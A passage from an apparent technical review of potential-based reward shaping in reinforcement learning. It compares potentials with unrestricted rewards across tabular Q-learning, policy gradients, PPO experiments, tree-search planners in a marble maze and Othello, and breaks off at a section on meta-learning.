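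The shift also changes what the end of an episode is worth to an agent that is still learning. With γ = 0.99, b = 1 lowers every potential by 100 except the final one, which stays at zero, so the last step earns about 100 extra. Müller and Kudenko tried several shifts with DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and an episode ends early if the pole falls. Agents with b at or below zero learned faster than without shaping, but those with b above zero failed almost completely, as one would expect if falling over earns a large bonus. In Mountain Car, a weak car must rock its way out of a valley and loses 1 point per step. Only b = 0 and b = 1 worked reliably there, and b = 1 worked best because it cancels the loss per step and makes arrival attractive.

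### Potentials that change in small steps

No shift corrects every potential. If Φ is positive, a step that raises it by δ gets a negative shaping reward whenever

δ < Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ.

For example, suppose Φ rises by 1/48 with each step towards the goal in the 25-by-25 grid, with γ = 0.95. A correct step from 0.5 to 0.521 then gets a bonus of 0.95 × 0.521 − 0.5, or about −0.005. Once Φ is above about 0.4, the bonus for every correct step is negative. Negative potentials instead reward small steps backwards. Müller and Kudenko conclude that a continuous potential, which can change by arbitrarily small amounts, always gives some steps a bonus with the wrong sign.

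They reduce the problem by replacing the potential Φ with B^Φ for some base B. An improvement in Φ then earns a positive bonus whenever it exceeds ln(1/γ)/ln B, and this threshold is the same in every state. With their base of 32 and γ = 0.95, the threshold is 0.015, which is less than 1/48, so every correct step in the example now earns a bonus. A larger base lowers the threshold further but never to zero. V* already has this exponential shape. In the grid, it grows by a factor of 1/γ with each step towards the goal, which makes the shaped reward of a correct step exactly zero.

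### How long the first trip to the goal can take

Koenig and Simmons showed that optimistic starting values spare an agent an exponentially long search for an unknown goal, but the search can still be long. Their paper *Exploration with and without a Map*, published three years earlier, gives its worst-case length. A Q-learner that has starting values of zero, loses 1 point per action and has a learning rate of 1 reaches a goal in at most on the order of n³ steps, where n is the number of states. This holds if actions have no random effects and every state is reachable from every other.

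They also proved that no algorithm that learns an action's effect only by trying it has a lower order of worst-case time. Their example is a row of states in which each state has one action leading to the next state and others leading back to earlier ones. In the worst case, the agent tries every backward action first and walks forward again each time. That takes at least (n³ − n)/6 steps, or 166,650 for 100 states.

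The bound also applies to an agent with V* as its potential. V* measures how good the current state is, but the agent doesn't know which untried action leads to a better state. If its table starts at zero, it tries the backward actions in the same order and takes the same number of steps. Choosing at random among untried actions would only about halve that number. An unrestricted reward can't improve on the bound either, because it also arrives after the action and the untried entries in each state start out equal. In this example, restricting rewards to potential-based forms doesn't slow learning in the worst case.

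Remembering where actions lead can help more than either kind of reward. Koenig and Simmons describe a variant of Q-learning that keeps a map and takes the shortest known path to the next untried action. In another of their examples, with 101 states, plain Q-learning can need at least 62,475 steps, while the variant never needs more than 3,974.

### Guarantees with an approximate V*

A later paper, *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022), analyzes how much an agent gains from a rough estimate of V*. It modifies UCBVI, an algorithm that estimates where each action leads and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. The modified version is given an estimate Ṽ and a factor β such that V* ≤ βṼ in every state. It scales the exploration bonus by the estimate and caps the computed value of each state s at βṼ(s).

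The cap allows the agent to ignore whole regions. Suppose a state has a true value of 10, and one action leads without immediate reward to a branch where Ṽ is 4. With β = 1.5, the branch can be worth at most 6, which is less than 10, so after enough tries the agent stops taking that action and never explores the states reachable only through it. With β = 3, the cap is 12, which is too high to rule out the branch.

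Gupta and colleagues bound the regret, the total return lost over T episodes compared with the optimal policy. For episodes of H steps and A actions, the main term of their bound is proportional to

H β Ṽ_max √(S_remain · A · T),

apart from logarithmic factors. Ṽ_max is the largest estimate and S_remain is the number of states that the estimate can't rule out. For plain UCBVI, H² takes the place of H β Ṽ_max and the full number of states takes the place of S_remain. If the estimate rules out half of the states, this term falls by about 29%, so the agent needs half as many episodes to reach the same average loss per episode.

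In simulated mazes, the imperfect estimates were V* multiplied by random factors. The version with both changes generally had the lowest regret, followed by the version with only the cap. The gain was larger in a corridor with the goal at one end and the agent in the middle, where half of the states are irrelevant, than in a corridor with only one way to go.

These results show what knowledge of V* is worth, but they don't measure the value of potential-based shaping. Gupta and colleagues changed the learner itself instead of adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to its reward. Using βṼ as the potential, with a table initialized to zeros, would reproduce only part of the effect, because the values would start at the cap but wouldn't be held there. Golowich and Moitra (2021), in *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?*, assume the learner is given predictions of the optimal Q-values, which also rank the actions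 within each state. If the predictions meet a fairly weak condition, the regret bound depends on the state-action pairs where they are badly wrong, instead of on all pairs.

For ε-greedy agents, *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* gives the best theoretical argument for unrestricted rewards. In one of its grids, the agent has 13 steps, just enough to reach the goal without a detour. With a reward only at the goal, an ε-greedy agent needs a number of episodes exponential in that number of steps. With small rewards every B steps along the shortest path, the bound on the number of episodes is exponential only in B. These rewards are not potential-based, and a potential would not change the measure that the bound depends on. However, the same rewards placed along a path to the wrong corner lead the agent there, and it then needs exponentially many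 episodes to discover the goal.

Like the binary-tree comparison by Dann and colleagues, this comparison doesn't account for starting values. With V* as the potential and all table values starting at zero, a greedy agent in such a grid would make each wrong move at most once. We can therefore infer little from the exponential gap in the theory about the gap between the best rewards of each kind.

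### What V* leaves to learn

With a perfect potential, the agent still has to find the best action in each state it visits. V* ranks states, so choosing an action requires knowing where each one leads. An agent with an accurate model of the environment could look one step ahead and act optimally without training. Without a model, it has to try actions, but it can judge each one by its immediate reward, and it doesn't have to learn what to do in states it never visits.

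But V* is most of the solution the agent is looking for. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't directly accessible and approximate it by training on related tasks. *MDP Geometry, Normalization and Reward Balancing Solvers* (Mustafin, Pakharev and colleagues, 2024) in effect turns the search for a perfect potential into a way to solve the task. Its algorithms repeatedly adjust the values of states, without changing how the actions compare, until a nearly optimal policy is trivial to find.

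A designer has at best an estimate of V*, and that estimate must be more accurate farther from the goal. In the 25-by-25 grid with γ = 0.95, two steps from the goal, a neighbor closer to the goal and one farther away differ in value by about 0.1. Next to the start corner, they differ by only about 0.01, so an error of that size in the estimate can make the wrong move look better than the right one. The agent then needs extra training to overcome the error, which reduces the speedup.

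## Neural networks and policy gradients: where the equivalence weakens

Wiewiora's theorem covers learners that store a separate value for each state-action pair. In a neural network, each adjustable weight affects the output in many states at once, so the theorem neither strictly limits what a potential can do nor guarantees that a good potential will speed up learning. Much of the algebra still holds, however, and it shows where a potential can have an effect.

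### Policy gradients

A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy directly instead of learning a table of values. A network outputs π(a|s), the probability of each action a in state s. After an episode, the method changes the network's weights in the direction

Σ ψ(sₜ, aₜ) Gₜ,

where the sum runs over the steps of the episode and Gₜ is the discounted return from step t onwards. ψ(s, a) is the gradient of ln π(a|s), which is the direction that makes action a more likely in state s. Actions followed by high returns therefore become more likely.

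Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, proved that a potential doesn't change this update on average. If the potential is zero where the episode ends, the bonuses from step t onwards telescope to −Φ(sₜ). Shaping therefore replaces Gₜ with Gₜ − Φ(sₜ), which adds −Φ(sₜ)ψ(sₜ, aₜ) to the update. The average of ψ over the actions the policy might take in a state is

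Σ π(a|s) ∇ln π(a|s) = Σ ∇π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Φ(s) is the same for every action, so the added term also averages to zero.

The potential does change how noisy the update is. Suppose a one-step task has a good action with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0. The policy has a single weight and currently picks each action half the time, so ψ is 0.5 for the good action and −0.5 for the bad one.

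| Potential | Update after the good action | Update after the bad action | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.5625 |

A potential of 0.5, the average reward, removes the noise entirely. A potential of 3 multiplies the variance by 25, and half of the updates then make the good action less likely. Gupta and colleagues show that in a one-step task, a positive potential always increases the variance if it is more than twice every possible reward. They suggest that V* may also increase the variance while the policy is still poor. In the five-by-five grid, V* is 0.48 in the start corner, and a randomly moving agent gets less than half of that unless it reaches the goal within 14 moves.

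This is a much weaker role than a potential has in tabular learning, where using V* as the potential and starting all values at zero lets a greedy agent avoid repeating any mistake. It also gives unrestricted rewards an advantage, since they can change the average update. For example, most policy-gradient methods weight every step of an episode equally even though the return discounts later steps, which biases the update. Gupta and colleagues prove that an unrestricted reward, used with a discount factor of zero, can correct this bias exactly. But that reward includes the value of each action under the current policy, so it would need to be recomputed whenever the policy changed.

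### Adding a critic

Actor-critic methods combine a policy, the actor, with a critic, which estimates the value V(s) of each state under the current policy. They judge a step by its temporal-difference error,

δ = r + γV(s') − V(s),

which is positive if the step turned out better than the critic's estimate. Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out what happens if the critic in the shaped task is V − Φ:

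[r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + γ[V(s') − Φ(s')] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s') − V(s).

Shaping lowers the value of every policy in state s by exactly Φ(s), so an accurate critic in the shaped task would output V(s) − Φ(s). With an exact critic, the potentials cancel in the policy's updates, so shaping has no effect on them.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, interpret the temporal-difference error as a shaped reward, with the critic as the potential. On this reading, an actor-critic agent already shapes its own reward, and a designer's potential is added to the critic. If a shaped agent's critic outputs U(s), its temporal-difference errors equal those of an unshaped agent whose critic outputs U(s) + Φ(s).

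That gives an exact equivalence for networks too, but the unshaped agent needs a critic that adds the fixed function Φ to a network's output, not just different starting weights. Φ has no weights to adjust, so equal errors produce equal changes in the two agents' networks. A designer could try to imitate this by training an ordinary critic to output Φ before learning starts, but later updates would alter that output everywhere, including in states the agent had not visited, while a fixed Φ stays exact. Φ can also carry information that the network's input lacks and that no starting weights could supply, such as the agent's position in a maze of which it sees only a small part.

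### Why shaping still changes learning

A new critic is rarely exact. Its output typically starts near zero, and the effect of shaping then depends on how the agent combines errors from successive steps. Schulman and colleagues' method, generalized advantage estimation, adds them up with weights 1, γλ, (γλ)² and so on, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. If the critic outputs zero everywhere, the shaping bonuses contribute

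−Φ(sₜ) + γ(1 − λ)[Φ(sₜ₊₁) + γλΦ(sₜ₊₂) + (γλ)²Φ(sₜ₊₃) + …].

At λ = 1, only −Φ(sₜ) remains, which has no effect on the average update. At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the action also gets credit for the potentials of the states that follow, with about two thirds of the weight on the next 17 states. An action that leads to more promising states therefore becomes more likely even if the agent has never reached the goal. Schulman and colleagues show that an inaccurate critic biases the update when λ is below 1. A good potential makes that bias useful, and the bias fades as the critic approaches V − Φ.

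Networks also differ from tables in that they generalize across states. In a table, an action keeps its starting value until the agent tries it. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) notes that a designer can make a network start with high values by adjusting its final layer, but training on some states then changes the values of others unpredictably. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) leaves the starting values near zero and shifts every reward instead. A positive shift raises the correct values above the network's initial output, so the agent behaves as if its starting values were pessimistic and avoids actions it has not seen.

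Many implementations also divide rewards by a running estimate of the spread of returns. Shaping usually changes that spread, which changes the size of the task reward that reaches the network. The divisor also changes during training, so the potentials no longer cancel exactly.

When a time limit cuts off an episode, a learner can assign the last state a value of zero, as if the episode had really ended, or it can bootstrap, which means using its own estimate of what would have followed. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a tabular Q-learner in a grid with two goals learned to always choose the more rewarding one only if it bootstrapped. For the potentials to cancel, a bootstrapping learner must keep the last state's potential, while a learner that treats the cut-off as an ending must set it to zero. If a bootstrapping learner sets it to zero, −γΦ(last state) is left over.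 Grześ's rule and Khabibullaev and Dandekar's exception to it can therefore both be correct, for different learners.

### An exact potential that gave no reliable gain

Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, tested V* itself as a potential for a deep learner trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common actor-critic method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Their task is a simulated market in which a broker chooses how fast to trade while clients' orders keep changing its inventory. Equations give the best action and its value in every state.

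With this potential, the expected reward for a step is a negative number times the squared distance between the chosen trading speed and the best one, so it is highest at the best speed and falls as the agent moves away from it. Wong and Campajola trained five pairs of agents for 4 million steps each, with the same initial weights and market paths within a pair. Shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14, and helped in three of the five pairs.

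Five pairs are too few to rule out a large gain in payoff. Unshaped agents averaged −5.75 and the optimal policy 0.13, and the interval for the gain includes values large enough to close that gap. The trading speeds are more informative. The typical error in speed was about 20 on a scale from −100 to 100. Shaping reduced it by 1.76, and the interval extends to a reduction of 8.02, which would still have left the agents far from the best action.

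The guidance is clear only on average, because V* also moves with every random change in the market. Shaping raised the standard deviation of the reward per step by about 75%. The agent used γ = 1 and λ = 0.99, so it evaluated each action using errors spread over roughly the next hundred steps, which probably made the effect of the action itself hard to detect. A learner that used only the immediate reward would have suited this potential better. Reward size also mattered, since multiplying all rewards by 100 in a separate test without shaping lowered the payoff in every run, by 29 on average.

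Wong and Campajola also found that the critics of unshaped agents could distinguish good states from bad ones. But the critics' rankings of two nearby trading speeds in the same state matched simulated returns in only 51.7% of 120 cases, which is about chance. The network itself may not have been the obstacle. When trained directly on the correct actions, it came within about 2 units of them, although this was in a simpler market without random client orders.

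### Shortest paths, straight lines and lava

Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments with a wall and a line of lava also used PPO, with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95. They did 160 runs, ten for each of 16 combinations of task, reward and field of view (seven by seven or five by five cells). They registered their main comparisons in advance. The agent had no memory, and the map changed in every episode.

On the lava task, the shortest-path potential raised the area under the success curve by 0.27 over no shaping with the larger view and by 0.35 with the smaller one. The 0.27 gain was barely significant (p = 0.0499), but the 0.35 gain was clearer. The shortest-path potential also beat the straight-line potential by 0.39 with the larger view and 0.34 with the smaller one. The straight-line potential had no detectable effect compared with no shaping (−0.12 and +0.02), though the intervals were wide enough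 to include a moderate gain or loss.

The unshaped agent's main difficulty was finding the gap in the lava. It seldom died after early training, and in 88% of the episodes that ran out of time, it had not yet crossed the line of lava. The shortest-path potential rewards moving towards the gap, while the straight-line potential often rewards moving towards the lava beside it. With the larger view, the agent ran out of time before crossing in 23% of all evaluation episodes under the straight-line potential, compared with 6% under the shortest-path one.

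The table gives the results with the smaller view. A run counts as failed if its final success rate was below 10%. Deaths are the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps.

| Potential | Wall: area under curve | Wall: failed runs | Lava: area under curve | Lava: failed runs | Lava: early deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0 of 10 | 0.44 | 2 of 10 | 19% |
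| Straight-line | 0.82 | 0 of 10 | 0.45 | 1 of 10 | 58% |
| Shortest-path | 0.65 | 3 of 10 | 0.79 | 0 of 10 | 43% |
| Shortest-path, raised by 1 | 0.61 | 2 of 10 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

With the smaller view, both potentials more than doubled early deaths, as the straight-line potential had with the larger view, but agents with the shortest-path potential still learned the lava task fastest. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried lowering the straight-line potential by 0.12 in cells next to lava, which made no measurable difference to learning. This is a poor deterrent because, under the rule for terminal states, an agent that steps into the lava from such a cell gets the 0.12 back on that step, so its bonus for dying is larger than before.

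The bonus for approaching the goal, with no penalty for retreating, left all 20 agents unable to learn. Under this bonus, moving back and forth between two cells forever earns a discounted total of about 2, while the task reward for reaching the goal is at most 1.

The failures on the wall task are harder to explain. With the smaller view, every unshaped agent learned the task, but three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar first suspected the discount factor. When potentials are negative, an agent that stands still gets a small positive bonus of (γ − 1)Φ(s) on every step. The discounted total for the episode is still correct, but the undiscounted sum of rewards grows with time. In the failed runs, agents collected 2.51 to 2.77 in total reward in episodes that timed out, but only 2.11 to 2.14 in episodes that reached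 the goal.

They tested this by raising the potential by 1 everywhere except at the end of an episode, which turns the bonus for standing still into a penalty. Two of ten runs still failed. The cause is unknown, but they suggest that the critic may be unable to learn V − Φ from such a small view, or that reward normalization may give the shaping the wrong scale. They chose the shifted potential after seeing the earlier failures. They also used one set of PPO settings for all rewards, so tuning might remove the problem too.

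### The agent's own estimate as the potential

A shortest-path potential needs a map, and V* needs the solution. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use whatever the agent has learned so far. Their potential is

Φ(s) = η max Q(s, ·),

where η is a fixed number and Q is the agent's current estimate. The potential changes with every update, and they prove that no fixed potential produces the same updates, so Wiewiora's theorem doesn't apply.

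When values are stored in a table, they prove that learning converges if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The highest action value in each state then converges to V*(s)/(1 + η), while the differences between actions stay the same, so the optimal policy does not change. With γ = 0.99, the upper limit is only about 0.005. The experiments with networks worked best with much larger values of η, which the proof does not cover.

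The main test used DQN on 40 Atari video games, with 10 million steps per run and five runs for each game and value of η. With the best nonzero η for each game, the score improved by more than 10% in 21 games, including five where it more than doubled. It got worse in six games, even though choosing the best of six values for each game favors shaping. The median score across games rose from 45% to 60% of human level, and an η of about 2 worked best overall.

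In simulated control tasks, shaping helped over a wide range of η in Pendulum, where the agent swings up a pendulum and balances it. The gain for Hopper, a one-legged robot, was small enough to be chance, and Humanoid showed no significant improvement. The benefit also depended on computing the potential from the network being trained. DQN keeps a second, slower-changing copy of that network to stabilize learning, and using the copy to compute the potential removed the gain.

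Part of the speedup may come from a higher effective learning rate rather than from guidance. Adamczyk and colleagues show that, for a learner that estimates only state values, their shaping is the same as multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by the same factor. At η = 2, this triples the learning rate. The equivalence isn't exact for DQN, where shaping also lowers the values of actions that currently look worse than the best one. But all the Atari agents had the same nominal learning rate of 0.0001, so an unshaped agent with a higher one might have matched some of the gain.

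## Marble Maze: potentials and unrestricted rewards tuned by the same method

A fair comparison of potentials with unrestricted rewards requires using both in the same agent and tuning both with the same algorithm. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011) made this comparison for planning agents in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*. These agents learn a model of where each action leads and use it before every move to simulate what could happen next. The unrestricted rewards did better, largely because they could correct errors in the planning.

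### The optimal reward problem

Sorg and colleagues treat reward design as an optimization problem. The environment, the task reward and the agent are fixed, including the agent's limitations, and the designer chooses only the reward R that the agent pursues. The optimal reward is

R* = argmax E[task return | the agent pursues R],

where the maximum is over some set of allowed rewards, such as all rewards or only the potential-based ones. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, had set out this framework from an evolutionary perspective.

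The solution depends on the agent, because an agent that already maximizes the task reward gains nothing from pursuing a different one. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) showed this with a simulated bird that looks for worms in three corridors and may need to look eight steps ahead to see one. The bird also received a reward for actions it had not taken recently. At some intermediate planning depths, this reward helped as much as at least two extra steps of lookahead, but it had no benefit at depths of eight or more.

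A learning agent is also limited by its training time. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) tests a tabular Q-learner in a six-by-six grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. Eating a worm earns 0.04. Eating a fish earns 1, but the agent must first carry a worm across the grid without eating it. The unrestricted reward has three adjustable numbers: one for having just eaten a fish, one for having just eaten a worm, and one for neither. Sorg compares the best values of these numbers with the task reward plus the best constant. Adding a constant is the same as using a constant potential in a task without terminal states.

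Learning to fish became worthwhile at a lifetime of about 40,000 steps with the best constant and 26,000 with the unrestricted reward. The unrestricted reward heavily penalized eating worms, so the agent didn't settle for them. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, which are too short to benefit from fishing, the best reward penalized eating fish instead.

This is a clear gain in learning speed, but only over the simplest kind of potential. A greedy agent that uses V* as its potential and starts with a table of zeros never repeats a mistake. The task has only about 430 combinations of cell, worm and action, so this agent should learn to fish long before 26,000 steps. However, V* requires far more knowledge than three numbers do.

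### Three planners and their errors

The 2011 comparison used planners because their errors are easy to separate. Each planner simulates H steps ahead from the current state, forming a tree of possible futures.

Full finite-horizon planning considers every action and every possible next state, weighting each state by its probability. If the model is accurate, the planner's only error is ignoring everything after step H. Adding V* to the value of the states where the tree stops eliminates this error, because the planner then computes the correct Q-value of every action.

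Sparse Sampling draws a fixed number of next states for each action instead of considering all of them. With four actions and two samples each, a tree of depth 3 has 8³ = 512 leaves. Sampling makes the estimates noisy, and taking the highest of several noisy estimates gives a value that is too high on average. Suppose two actions are both worth 0.5, and each estimate is 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. The higher estimate is then 0.6 three quarters of the time, so it averages 0.55. Both errors occur at every level of the tree, so they grow with depth.

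UCT, a common form of Monte Carlo tree search, simulates a fixed number of complete trajectories. At each step it first tries every action once, and afterwards picks the one with the highest value of

average return + c√(log n / nₐ),

where n is the number of visits to that state at that depth, nₐ is the number of times UCT has tried the action there, and c sets how much it explores. The average includes early trajectories in which UCT was still trying bad moves. If a junction has one move worth 1 and three moves worth 0, its average after four visits is 0.25, although its true value is 1. Sorg and colleagues call this search-control bias. It shrinks as the number of trajectories grows.

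### Potentials as values at the leaves

When a planner adds a potential-based bonus to the task reward, the bonuses along a simulated trajectory from the current state s₀ to the last state s_H telescope to γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀), as they do over an episode. All trajectories start in s₀, so −Φ(s₀) doesn't affect which action looks best, and the potential matters only through the value it adds to the last state of each trajectory. This is a leaf evaluation, which Claude Shannon described for chess programs in 1950. Conversely, any leaf evaluation can serve as a potential. Φ(s_H) is not set to zero here because the task continues after the simulation stops.

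These three planners choose the same actions in both cases because, at every point in the tree, the leftover term is minus the potential of the state there, which is the same for all actions at that point. Equal totals don't guarantee this for every approximate planner.

A potential's influence doesn't fade here as it does in tabular Q-learning, because a planner builds a new tree before every move and uses the leaf values each time.

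### Rewards that depend on the path

Sorg and colleagues use two short trajectories to show what a potential can't do. Both begin in s₁ and end in s₃ after two steps, but one passes through s₂ and the other through s₄. The task reward is zero throughout. With a potential, both have a planned return of γ²Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₁). With an unrestricted reward, the returns are

R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γR(s₂, a₂, s₃) and R(s₁, a₁, s₄) + γR(s₄, a₂, s₃),

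which can differ. An unrestricted reward can therefore make a planner prefer one route to a state over another of the same length.

This can help a planner that makes errors inside the tree, but not an exact planner, which is already optimal with V* at the leaves. Suppose s₂ is next to a pit, and a move from there slips into the pit with probability 0.1. With two samples per action, Sparse Sampling misses the slip 81% of the time, and the two routes then look equally good. An unrestricted reward can correct for this by penalizing every move through s₂. Lowering Φ(s₂) doesn't affect the comparison unless the simulation ends at s₂.

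### The experiment

The Marble Maze is a five-by-five grid with eight pits and the start and goal in opposite corners. Reaching the goal earns 1 and returns the agent to the start. Falling into a pit also returns it to the start, but earns nothing. A move fails with probability 0.2, sending the agent to either side with equal probability. Each trial used a new maze, drawn at random from all solvable mazes, and the agent learned its model by counting where its moves led.

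The unrestricted reward was a table with one number for every combination of state, action and next state. The potential was a table with one number per state. Both started out equivalent to the task reward, and the same algorithm, policy gradient for reward design (PGRD), tuned both. Sorg, Singh and Lewis had introduced PGRD a year earlier in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*.

PGRD treats the entries of the reward table as the parameters of a policy. The agent plans with its current reward and picks a move with a softmax over the planned values. PGRD then calculates how a small change in each entry would have changed the probability of that move, and adds the result to a running sum in which older moves count for less. When task reward arrives, PGRD changes the entries in the direction that makes the recent moves more likely. The calculation is approximate for UCT because it ignores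 how the reward affects which trajectories the planner simulates.

Sorg and colleagues chose the best learning rate separately for each kind of reward and each planning depth. They also tested two other potentials. One was the highest Q-value in each state, which Sarsa learned from the task reward while the agent was running. The other was the exact V*.

### Results by planning depth

With Sparse Sampling, two samples per action and 100 trials, agents using the unrestricted rewards earned more per step than agents using the learned potentials at every depth from 1 to 4, and behaved close to optimally at each. Sarsa's potentials came second and those tuned by PGRD came last.

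For the UCT experiment, Sorg and colleagues removed the random slips so that sampling noise could not explain the result. UCT simulated 100 trajectories before each move, and the researchers tested depths from 1 to 15, with 50 trials at each depth. The unrestricted rewards again came close to optimal at every depth. PGRD's potentials did better at depth 5 than at depth 15.

Deeper planning helped agents with only the task reward, because they could see rewards farther away. But it made potentials less useful, since a deeper tree has more room for errors between the current state and the leaves. Even the exact V*, used as a potential, did better at depth 1 than at depth 3 with Sparse Sampling, and better at depth 5 than at depth 15 with UCT. With UCT at depth 5, a potential tuned by PGRD beat V*. The best potential for a limited planner can therefore differ from the correct values, because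 it can partly compensate for the planner's mistakes.

Sorg and colleagues report these results as learning curves, which show the order of the methods more clearly than the size of the differences. The shortest possible route between the corners takes eight moves, so no agent can average more than 0.125 per step.

### Where the difference comes from

The experiment comes closer than most to isolating the effect of the reward's form, since PGRD tuned both kinds of reward for the same agent in the same mazes. But PGRD didn't tune both kinds equally well. With Sparse Sampling, Sarsa found better potentials than PGRD did, so PGRD had not found the best ones. The gap between the two rewards tuned by PGRD is therefore larger than the loss from the potential-based form alone.

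The unrestricted table can also store the solution. A reward of 0 for the best action in each state and −1 for every other action makes Sparse Sampling choose correctly at any depth, whatever it samples. In their PGRD paper, Sorg and colleagues proved that a full reward table can produce any softmax policy, even if the planner's model is wrong. Tuning such a table amounts to searching for a policy directly, which helps explain why the result hardly depended on planning depth.

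With a potential, the planner has to rank actions using its noisy tree. Sarsa's Q-values ranked the actions, but the agent discarded that ranking when it kept only the highest value in each state.

A slightly different planner would remove much of the potential-based form's handicap in these mazes. A move has at most three possible outcomes, so an exact one-step planner needs to consider at most 12 next states, and Sparse Sampling already draws 8 at depth 1. With V* as the potential and an accurate model, the exact planner would act optimally. In the maze without slips, UCT has no search-control bias at depth 1, because the search includes no later moves. The potential-based form is therefore a large handicap here only if the designer must keep a planner that samples too little or looks too far ahead. That constraint is artificial in a maze with 25 cells but realistic in a task with too many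 states to enumerate.

The results are also weaker evidence about learning speed than about final performance. PGRD tunes the reward while the agent is running, so the curves include the steps spent on tuning, over tens of thousands of moves. But Sorg and colleagues did not measure how many steps each agent needed to reach a given level, and the curves don't account for computing time. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, criticized earlier work on optimal rewards for ignoring the computing time needed to find the reward. They argued that an agent should get credit for a better reward only if it beats an agent that spends the same computing time on planning, and they reported such gains in several small tasks and in Othello. This is a stricter test of learned rewards in general, but it compares them with the task reward, not with potentials.

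### Othello with equal numbers of parameters

Another objection is that the unrestricted table had many more parameters to tune. A potential for a maze has 25, while the unrestricted table has roughly 200 entries for transitions that can occur. In the dissertation, Sorg repeated the comparison in Othello with 64 parameters for each kind of reward, one per square.

Each parameter is multiplied by +1 if its square holds one of the agent's pieces, −1 if it holds an opponent's piece and 0 if it is empty. The sum is the position's score. The potential-based reward is the new position's score minus the old one's, while the unrestricted reward is the new position's score alone. Because there is no discounting, the potential-based rewards over a simulated line of play add up to the last position's score plus a constant, while the unrestricted rewards add up to the total of the scores of every position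 reached.

The agent used UCT with 100 trajectories and played up to 50,000 games against an opponent that planned equally far ahead but pursued only the task reward. Sorg compared the unrestricted reward with potentials from PGRD and Sarsa, and with one learned from a million games of self-play.

| Moves planned ahead | Unrestricted reward compared with the potentials |
|---|---|
| 2 | No better |
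| 16 | Better than all of them |
| 32 | Not significantly different from the best one |

The result at depth 16 shows that unrestricted rewards can outperform potentials without having more parameters. At depth 2 there is little search-control bias to correct. Sorg suggests that at depth 32 the bias was too strong for either kind of reward to correct, since 100 trajectories cover very little of such a deep tree. The best potential at that depth came from Sarsa after about 15,000 games and then got worse with further training.

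A designer who uses potentials could plan less far ahead, so we should also compare the best agents of each kind against the same opponent. Against the opponent that looks 2 moves ahead, the unrestricted agent with a depth of 16 scored about 0.94 out of 1, and the self-play potential with a depth of 2 scored 0.88. The remaining difference is modest, and the unrestricted agent simulated eight times as far ahead. Its reward had also adapted to an opponent of this general type, whereas the self-play potential came from games between agents that didn't plan.

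### Later tests with planners

*Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2016) extended PGRD to Atari games, before later methods learned intrinsic rewards for agents that don't plan. A neural network took the last four screens as input and produced a bonus for each action, which UCT added to the change in score. Tuning lasted at most 5,000 games or a million steps per title. The bonus significantly improved the score in 18 of 25 games, and more than tenfold in four of them.

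Computing the bonus took about as much extra time as doubling either the planning depth or the number of trajectories. In 15 of the 18 games, the bonus raised the score more than either alternative did. In Q\*bert, for example, the mean score rose from 2,706 to 47,599 with the bonus but only to 6,444 with deeper planning.

Guo and colleagues did not test a potential, so we can't attribute these gains to dropping the potential-based restriction. One of their examples suggests that a potential could have produced some of them. The Q\*bert bonus penalized moves off the edge of the pyramid, because the fall takes many steps and the game registers the lost life only at the end. A low potential for states in which the character is falling would also penalize those moves whenever the planner's simulation stopped during the fall.

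By contrast, Boeckx and Neyt (2026), in *Integrating Potential-Based Reward Shaping into AlphaZero*, tested potentials but no unrestricted reward. AlphaZero combines tree search with a neural network that learns from self-play. Their potential scored Othello positions by seven handwritten criteria, such as mobility and control of the corners, and they used it only during training. They counted the training iterations needed to win 75% of games against Edax, an Othello program, at the strongest setting they used.

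On its own, adding the potential to the search made training slightly slower. Training the network to also predict the potential helped a little, but not always. Only the two changes together consistently beat ordinary AlphaZero, and their advantage shrank as the number of simulations grew.

The slower training is weak evidence against potentials, because the search used only the potential-based bonus for the last step, not the sum over all steps. Boeckx and Neyt added a fraction of γΦ(leaf) − Φ(parent) to the network's value for each leaf, where the parent is the position one move earlier. Including the bonuses for the earlier steps would have canceled the parent's potential and left only the potentials of the leaf and the current position. Without those earlier bonuses, the same position can receive different values depending on the move that led to it, so the bonus is no longer equivalent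 to a leaf evaluation.

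## Meta-learned potentials against learned intrinsic rewards

A planner can use a new reward on its next move, but a learning agent must first train for many steps to turn the reward into a policy. For learning agents, one research group automatically tuned unrestricted rewards. Another group learned potentials and reported in 2021 that these worked better. Most of this work uses meta-learning, in which an outer loop trains on many related tasks to find something that speeds up learning on new ones.

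### Differentiating through the agent's update

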